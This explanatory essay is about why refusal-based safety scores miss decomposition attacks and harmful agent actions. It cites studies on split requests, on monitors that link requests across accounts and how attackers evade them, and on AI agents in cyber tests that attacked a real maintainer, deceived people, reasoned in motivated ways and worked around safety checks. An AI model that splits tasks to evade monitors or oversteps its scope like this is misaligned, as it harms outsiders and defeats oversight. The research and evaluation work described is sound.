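An internal signal of harm doesn't help when nothing in the request is harmful. In split misuse, which researchers call a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into several requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers. Unlike a jailbreak, this doesn't require the model to break its developer's rules.

### A task in four parts

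Suppose a harmful task requires four pieces of help, A, B, C and D. Honest users ask for the same pieces in the same words, but for other reasons. In a month they ask for A 5,000 times, B 2,000 times, C 800 times and D 40 times. An attacker asks for each piece once.

A rule based only on the current request has to treat identical requests alike. If it allows D 70% of the time, that rate applies to honest users and the attacker alike. If it always allows all four pieces, the attacker always completes the task. To be certain of stopping the attacker, it must deny at least one piece to everyone. Denying D refuses the fewest honest requests, 40. Denying D half the time would halve the attacker's chance on a single attempt and refuse about 20 honest requests.

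No rule that judges each request alone, however sophisticated, can do better than chance here. For each piece, Youden's J is exactly 0 at any threshold, because the harmful and legitimate requests that the rule is supposed to separate are identical.

Suppose a developer tests a model on these requests. The harmful set contains the whole task as one request, which the model refuses. The benign set contains A, B, C and D, and the model answers all four. The model gets a perfect score, refusing 100% of harmful requests and 0% of benign ones, but an attacker can still use it to complete the task. Unlike failures caused by poor prompts or unreliable judges, this one involves no wrong labels, so a better judge would give the same score.

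The argument depends on the premise that honest users and attackers ask for the same things in the same way. If attackers word their requests differently, a rule can use the difference to tell them apart. If almost no honest user wants D, refusing it to everyone does little harm to honest users. Experiments are needed to measure how closely real misuse fits the premise.

### Harm as information gained

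Per-prompt scoring treats harm as a property of a single answer, whereas Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, treat it as something the attacker learns. They distinguish a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who wants information and doesn't care which outputs supply it. A tester can check each response for the forbidden output, but has to examine the whole exchange to measure what an inferential adversary learns.

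In their experiments the attacker is a small language model answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The researchers compare the probability it gives to the correct answer before and after it has questioned a larger model:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown. Multiplying by p_after gives little weight to growth from one tiny probability to another. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first has a leakage of 1.98 and the second only 0.02.

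Suppose an attacker starts with 25% confidence, and four answers raise it to 35%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Measured separately, no answer leaks more than 0.24, so a filter that allowed up to 0.5 per answer would pass all four, even though together they leak 1.15.

Glukhov and colleagues filtered both the larger model's inputs and its outputs with Llama Guard 3, and used only questions that it classified as unsafe. They then compared two attacks, splitting the questions and using one well-known automated jailbreak.

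| Attacking model and subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, split questions | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

In every row, splitting leaked more and set off the filter less often, although chance could explain the difference in leakage for Mistral in chemistry. An attack typically took six exchanges, so the filter usually flagged nothing.

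The paper also works out what a guarantee against such an attacker would cost. The developer sets a limit on leakage per answer and withholds some answers at random to stay within it. The model's real answer gets through with probability:

t = leakage limit per answer / leakage of the worst possible answer

The model gives its answer with probability t, the leakage limit per answer divided by the most an answer could leak (or with certainty, if the limit is higher than the worst case). Suppose the developer will tolerate a total leakage of 0.5 over ten exchanges. If the leaks add up, each answer may leak 0.05. If the worst answer could leak 0.5, t is 0.1, and the model returns a blank nine times in ten. Honest users get the same blanks, so the model is a tenth as useful to them.

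Glukhov and colleagues prove a result that applies beyond crude defenses such as random blanks. Under any defense that guarantees a limit on leakage, an honest user can learn little more than that limit unless they want to know something different from what the attacker wants to know. The loss of useful information therefore falls mostly on people who work on dangerous subjects, such as vaccine researchers. The proof doesn't give the size of this loss in practice, because nobody can calculate the worst possible leakage of an open-ended chatbot or list what every attacker already knows.

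### Combining models that are each safe

An attacker who splits a task can send the parts to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that many harmful tasks combine a hard but innocent part with an easy but harmful one. A frontier model will do the first, and a weaker model with little safety training can do the second. Neither model could complete the task alone, since the frontier model would refuse the harmful part and the weaker one would fail at the hard part.

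In their main experiment, the researchers tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the frontier model in the table, never produced such a program when the researchers asked it directly.

| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus | Gain in percentage points |
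|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The researchers also had each model do the split task by itself. Llama 2 70B reached only 3.3%, so most of its gain came from Opus's code, not from splitting the work.

The headline result, 43% compared with 2%, is the largest gain in the table. Mixtral could already write a quarter of the flawed programs without help, and it gained only six points. On malicious scripts, a harder task, Mixtral's success rate roughly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.5%.

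GPT-4 may have misjudged some of the code, and a model wrote the problems. But in a similar experiment with image generators, the researchers labelled the results by hand without knowing which method produced each one. Neither generator alone made more than 2% of the requested explicit images in unrealistic settings, but together they made 30%.

Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned frontier model could enable harm without producing a malicious output. This follows from their setup, in which Opus was given only ordinary programming problems and solved them. A harmlessness test would have rated each answer harmless.

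### Splitting pays only where the model refuses

To measure how much a strong model helps an attacker, a tester needs tasks that the attacker can't do without it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that most safety benchmarks are too easy for this. Weak models with little safety training scored over 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench. Tests of dangerous knowledge are also unsuitable, because models rarely refuse the questions. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set.

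The researchers therefore built a set of questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models without such training can answer. They started with 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. They defined uplift as:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

The table gives results on the 50 biology questions. "Best jailbreak" is the most successful of four methods, and "split" is the researchers' improved version of splitting.

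| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting a question into separate requests added 49 points for GPT-5, which refused almost everything, and under four points for o3-mini, which mostly answered. When a model was willing to answer a question directly, splitting it made the results worse, as Brown and colleagues showed with GPT-4.1 on an easier set of questions that it answers freely. Splitting loses information, so it is worth doing only to get around a refusal.

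A refusal rate is therefore least informative about split misuse for the models that score best on it. GPT-5 looks about sixty times as safe as o3-mini when asked directly (1.3% against 77.7%), but only 1.6 times as safe when the attacker splits the question.

Refusing still had some effect. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so about half of them did not look innocent enough to answer. An attacker also got less help from GPT-5 than from Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini, although GPT-5 is no less knowledgeable. And because the questions are multiple-choice, part of the 50.6% score comes from guessing. The weak model alone scored near chance, so if chance is one in four, GPT-5's help added about 26 points.

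### Split tasks in testing and in use

The best recent evidence on a frontier model comes from the company Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the testers spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce, in a sandbox, an attack on a publicly documented software vulnerability.

The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak. They reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic permits. In the other ten, the testers split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic also permits. Those requests left out the target and the overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

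Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit with the help of a weaker model, and the other six produced none. In three of those four, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's harmless material. In the fourth, which concerned a well-known vulnerability from 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

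Fable 5.1 gave no answer that Anthropic's policy forbids in any of the four sessions, so it would have received full marks under per-prompt scoring. Its refusals did make the testers' work harder, because they had to get the most harmful steps from another model, adapt their approach to each task and revise it by hand. They averaged one working exploit about every 18 hours.

Real attackers have used the same approach. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Claude Code did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government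 agencies, and broke into a handful.

The case isolates the effect of splitting less well than the Trajectory Labs tests do, because the operators also lied. They posed as employees of cybersecurity firms and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The report doesn't show how far the operators would have got with only the split tasks or only the false story.

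Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, and not because of any single request. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Some of the intrusions had succeeded before the activity exposed the attack, and a slower attacker would have been less conspicuous.

### Monitoring more than one request

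The four-part argument doesn't apply to a monitor that can assess requests together. If the monitor links requests for A, B and C to one person, the service can refuse that person D and still give D to everybody else. How well this works depends on how many of the attacker's requests the monitor can connect.

Detecting split misuse already works well within one conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used GPT-4.1 mini to monitor AI agents attempting hard cybersecurity exercises. At modest false alarm rates, it caught essentially every attack split within a single conversation. It caught about 20% of attacks spread over separate accounts.

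OpenAI has extended monitoring to several conversations with the same person. It says its updates help ChatGPT recognize risk that emerges gradually, such as signs that a user may be thinking of suicide or of hurting someone. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT for Context-Aware Safety in Sensitive Talks*, the system carries summaries from one chat to the next. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for self-harm, but those figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

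These improve on per-prompt scoring, but they deal with an easier problem. Unlike someone splitting up an attack, a person in distress usually has no reason to hide that their chats are connected.

The 2025 study of covert misuse tested whether monitoring each account's requests could detect users who deliberately conceal misuse. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. On single requests from split tasks, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60. Training on examples of such requests raised this to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues then kept each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30, and had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, judge them together. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but false alarms rose sharply when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful.

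The 2026 study also connected requests from different accounts. Its monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic never needs this last step, so most users notice no delay. The researchers hid attacks in ordinary coding and web traffic.

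| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Joining requests across accounts helped in both settings and stopped attacks earlier. But both monitors did worse when there was more honest traffic, and a real service has far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one. A refusal rate of 1.47% would also interrupt 14,700 of every million honest conversations. Brown and colleagues state that their monitor does not solve the problem, since an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the parts can still complete some of the task.

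### When the service can't tell who is asking

The honest traffic in that experiment was ordinary work, not requests for the same pieces the attacker wanted. The four-part argument is hard to answer when honest users also ask for those pieces. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test around that case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

Researchers assembled 91 programming tasks with a harmful purpose. Commercial models refuse every task when asked for it whole. Together, the tasks need 365 separate pieces of functionality, for which the researchers collected 11,393 honest requests. They checked each request by running the resulting code. An attacker can send each request from a new identity that the service cannot link to the others, then combine the answers elsewhere.

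They first worked out the best that any defense could do. Their ideal defender knows exactly which piece each request supplies and which requests come from the same visible user. The only thing it doesn't know is who will put the answers together. If nothing about the attacker's identity stands out and there are no second attempts, then for a single task:

lowest possible attack success = 1 − (honest requests blocked / honest requests for the least wanted piece)

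In the four-part example, blocking 10 of the 40 honest requests for D would reduce the attacker's chance to 75%, and reducing it to zero would require blocking all 40. Knowing exactly what each request is for would not improve this tradeoff.

The defender can do much better if honest users are recognizable. Suppose all 40 requests for D come from one company whose staff ask for it regularly. The service can block the first request from any unfamiliar source and accept the company's requests after that, so it blocks one honest request instead of 40. On the full set of tasks, stopping every one-attempt attack meant blocking 17.54% of the honest requests (1,998 of 11,393) when every user was unfamiliar, but about 0.80% when users came back in recognizable groups.

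Second attempts remove most of this advantage. In the favorable case, the attack success rate rose to 37% with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen. The service can't treat retries as proof of misuse, because honest users also try again when they are wrongly blocked.

Actual defenses did worse than the ideal one. Sun and colleagues tested eight, including an adapted version of the monitor that groups requests across accounts. They allowed each to block at most 1% of the matched honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the main test, the best defense within those limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. The adapted monitor could stay within the limits only by blocking nothing.

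Five of the eight scoring methods were very good at telling requests for the sensitive pieces from ordinary traffic, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But once the researchers removed a stock phrase that appeared only in the honest requests, these methods performed close to chance at telling an attacker's request from an honest one for the same piece. A defense that had information about who was combining the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone. Better scoring of individual requests could not supply that information.

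These results depend on how many honest people ask for the same pieces. With only one honest request for each attack request, one defense held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, though success rose to 84% by the fifth. The researchers also created the honest requests themselves to match the attacker's. There is no public data on how often real users ask for the same things as real attackers, so the study shows what happens when they do, but not how common that is. Brown and colleagues' ordinary traffic was probably too easy to tell apart from an attack, while Sun and colleagues' matched requests may be too hard to tell apart from one.

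Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs other information or controls, such as reliable identification, payment, limits on new accounts or restricted access to tools. Anthropic reached a similar view about risky but legitimate security work, such as testing a client's defenses by breaking in. Its framework for Fable 5's cyber safeguards states that context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are trustworthy, it expects to block such work for everyone. The four-part argument predicts this choice for a developer who cannot identify its users and considers the harm serious enough. Vetting users avoids a blanket block, but it reduces their privacy and excludes anyone who can't get approval.

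### How much help do split requests give?

Split misuse matters only if the pieces help the attacker do something they couldn't do otherwise. Several experiments found large gains. In the 2026 monitoring study, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it could send disguised parts of them to GPT-5.2. When Sun and colleagues screened 491 harmful tasks, splitting produced a complete working result for 262 (53%), with each request sent only once.

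The laboratory studies tend to use tasks where uplift is likely. Sun and colleagues excluded tasks that the attacker's own model could complete. Brown and colleagues kept about 1% of the candidate questions for their 2025 set, partly by selecting ones that weak models had got wrong. This is a reasonable way to study uplift, but it provides little evidence about what share of harmful projects would get uplift.

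Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce results comparable to Trajectory Labs' four exploits without help from Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 provided almost no uplift in those sessions, and the ten split sessions were little cause for concern. But this is only an expectation. Testing it would require giving the same testers 74 hours with only the weaker model. The tasks also used publicly documented vulnerabilities, where a frontier model probably helps least because anyone can read about them.

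In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check all its results. This made Claude less useful to them, but they still handed over most of their tactical work and broke into several organizations. They clearly gained something, at least in speed and labor, and a similar group would gain more from more reliable models.

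In another case, the model probably helped only a little. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about subjects such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A model that answers such a question is behaving correctly, and a search engine would have answered it too.

Splitting a task into separate requests should help a misuser most when the hard part is innocent and the harmful part is easy. If the hard part is distinctive and few honest people ask for it, a model can refuse it without turning away many honest users, so ordinary refusal training is useful protection. A per-prompt score can measure that protection if the test includes the distinctive parts as well as the whole task.

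The score can't measure how much the model helps an attacker, because that also depends on what the attacker already has. In the experiment with flawed programs, Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate of an attacker using Llama 2 70B by 41 percentage points and that of an attacker using Mixtral by six, although its refusals were the same in both cases.

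## Do harmless answers predict harmless actions?

In split misuse, somebody wants the harm, but an agent (a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages) can also do harm that nobody asked for. The harm can lie entirely in the agent's actions, while everything it writes seems harmless. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic lists a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. A judge that read only Claude's statement about who wrote the code would have had no reason to mark it as harmful.

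Because a harmless response rate covers only harmful requests, it leaves out whatever a model does while working on a legitimate task.

### An attack that nobody requested

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and took actions that affected real people or organizations.

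In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with third-party software. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI said in a statement reported by Out-Law that it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person.

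A configuration error had left the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward unusual methods. AISI had also not told them to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). According to Cyber Daily, the institute said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A harmless response rate of 97% could easily encourage people to assume that they don't.

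### What the model said and what it did

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers changed the information available to the model by adding up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

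With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 statements in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", a prohibition the statements should already have implied, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

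Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would do harm. The size of the gap between their answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and many of its arguments were poor. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a synthetic environment, when the year really was 2026. If the model had merely been confused, some of its bad arguments should have supported the opposite conclusion. But all the clearly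 invalid ones the researchers found supported the conclusion that let it continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

Anthropic found the same pattern in its September 2026 assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from that run, and they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the run. A test made of such isolated pieces would therefore have overestimated the model's judgment over a whole task.

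The gap between judgment and conduct also appears outside hacking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and later rationalized it in a simulated business.

Nobody has established the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but such reasoning didn't become more common during training, which is evidence against the training tasks directly rewarding it.

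### What a score of 97% could have predicted

In June, Anthropic had measured Mythos 5's harmless response rate at 97.09%. The nine bad runs out of 43, or 21%, don't show that this score was wrong, because it measures how the model responds to people who ask for harm, and AISI had asked for something legitimate. A model could score 100% and still attack the maintainer in every run, so the score was no assurance against this kind of failure.

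The 21% comes from a cyberattack task with no apparent solution, run with the usual safeguards off, so it doesn't show how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary work either. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. However, only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to attack a real system.

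AISI's replays are better evidence on whether answers predict actions, because AISI kept the model and the information the same and changed only the form of the test. A judge would have marked many of Mythos 5's answers about the attack as harmless, but they did not predict what it did next.

Anthropic's other tests had given some warning, but observing the model's actions had revealed only the kind of problem, not how severe it could get. The June system card reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activations indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. But Anthropic writes that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

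### Newer models and the problem of recognized tests

To see how common the behavior was, AISI placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a specified target. The researchers recorded how far a model went toward attacking someone outside the exercise, from investigating a third party to trying to deliver malicious code. They also looked at the explanations models gave in their written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

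| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
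| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Like AgentHarm's scores, this score doesn't distinguish restraint from incompetence.

These models' harmless response rates would have been poor predictors of the results in the table. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scored within half a percentage point of each other on Anthropic's harmful requests (97.46% and 97.09%), but Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery least often, in one of 300 runs, even though Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, had the lowest harmless response rate (94.67%). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Opus 4.8's attempt rate may be too low because the model ran out of room for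 text in 153 of its 200 runs.

That record may make Mythos 5.1 look safer than it is. Suspicion that the exercise was a test of alignment appeared much more often in the newer Claude models' written reasoning than in that of Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not do so in real work.

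Suspecting that nothing is real could instead make a model more willing to attack. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real network. But the attacks went outside its instructions either way, and Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when it attacked a real person. AISI recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

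Anthropic's replication gave less reassuring results for the newer models. In an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, whereas AISI had found rates of 1% or less for these two models. The tests used different scenarios and counted different things as harmful, so a low rate of harmful actions generalizes no better from one test to another than a harmlessness score does.

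### The same model inside a science agent

A model's answers can also change when a developer builds it into an agent, even if its weights stay the same. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific research. A harness supplies instructions and tools and may call the model several times before answering. The researchers tested 50 requests that asked for chemical compounds to be made more harmful, both in plain form and under an automated adaptive attack.

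| Model, harness and type of request | Refused, model alone | Refused, in harness | Harmful help, model alone | Harmful help, in harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, plain | 98.7% | 18.7% | 1.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in ChemToolAgent, adaptive attack | 80% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 in CACTUS, adaptive attack | 10% | 40% | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-6-Luna in ChemToolAgent, plain | 46.0% | 64.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
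| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent, plain | 46.0% | 8.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

The first two rows are alarming, especially the first, because those requests were not disguised. But CACTUS made GPT-5.2 refuse more and help less under attack. A score for the model alone therefore can't be corrected for the harness by a standard amount.

In the last row, GPT-6-Luna almost stopped refusing inside DrugAgent, yet it gave harmful help slightly less often, so refusal rates are a poor measure of harm here. A keyword rule counted the refusals, and a panel of three GPT-5.5 judges assessed the harm. An incomplete or technically useless answer counts as neither a refusal nor harmful help. DrugAgent also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of its answers may have been less useful than the judges thought, and no chemist checked them.

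GPT-6-Luna's results also offer some support for testing the model alone, but only when nobody is attacking it. On plain requests, the model gave harmful help 2.7% of the time on average when tested alone, and no more often in any of the five harnesses. Under the adaptive attack, harmful help rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%.

Switching off the tools in one harness, Biomni, did not lower GPT-5.5's rate of harmful help under attack, which was 60% without them and 56% with them. The instructions or the repeated calls to the model may matter more than the tools. Lee and colleagues did not separate these causes, and they ran each adaptive attack only once.

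### How developers score actions

Developers have started to grade agents' actions. OpenAI's safe completion rate covers actions as well as responses, so a polite message can't make up for a harmful command. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, yet UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often than Sol. These results can both be right, because OpenAI's benchmarks come from users' conversations, while AISI gave the model a permitted goal and checked whether it used forbidden means to reach it.

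The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests of malicious use in coding, computer use and influence campaigns. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but still helped with benign and dual-use security work. These tests are useful because an agent that accepts such a request can do the damage itself. But like harmful-request tests without tools, they begin with a person asking for something harmful, and the model can pass by declining. They share those tests' main limitation and would not detect an agent that picks a harmful method for a legitimate task.

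Anthropic looks for that failure separately, through an automated audit of the model's behavior and by monitoring its own staff's use of the model. The monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A rate per completion makes an agent look safer than a rate per task, because a completion is a single output from the model and a long task can take hundreds. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of including such an action, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. The true figure could well be lower.

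An agent's reasoning can also mislead judges, much as refusal wording misled guard models, except that here the agent produces the misleading text itself. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the attack on the Python repository, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked that attack.

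Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and expects that other gaps remain. A developer can write harmful requests for each category in its usage policy, but it is much harder to list in advance every harmful shortcut an agent might find in a legitimate task.

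## Is safety a property of a model, and what else can be measured?

Mythos 5's attack on a real software project depended partly on the circumstances of the test, such as an exercise with no apparent solution. Some researchers think safety nearly always depends on such circumstances, and that it makes little sense to call a model safe or unsafe by itself.

### Requests without their context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious content is in the attachment or the linked web page, which the model never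 receives. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biology and disinformation. Most questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon are about synthetic biology in general, so to guarantee that a model never helps, it would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarize true stories for someone who adds a misleading context. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

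As with split misuse, honest and dishonest users ask for the same thing, but here the difficulty arises within a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

The essay is mostly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. It also makes exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children. An earlier exception for intimate images of people who had not consented was withdrawn because a model can't know whether someone consented. The essay still says that refusing to make any intimate images can be worthwhile, since this inconveniences honest users far less than refusing to write emails.

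Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also think training models to refuse has some use. The two sides still disagree about how often a model has enough context to judge a request.

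Models probably have more context now than in 2024. A chatbot that drafts one email doesn't see the malicious attachment, but an agent that also builds the web page and sends the messages sees it. A careful attacker can still hide the purpose of the work by lying or by splitting it up, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. So the essay's argument is weaker than it was for careless misusers, but still strong for careful ones.

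The argument that safety is not a property of a model is weakest for harm that nobody requested. In the AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in most runs, while several other models, including Claude Opus 5, almost never did. The challenges were the same, so most of that difference must have come from the models. But Opus 5 behaved much worse in Anthropic's exercise. An attack rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a report that names only the model is incomplete.

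### Where researchers draw the boundary

Fairness researchers had described a similar mistake several years earlier. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call it the framing trap, which they define as failing to model the whole system in which people want a social goal such as fairness to hold. Their example is software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its designers may guarantee that the scores treat racial groups alike, but judges decide who goes free, and they don't always follow the scores.

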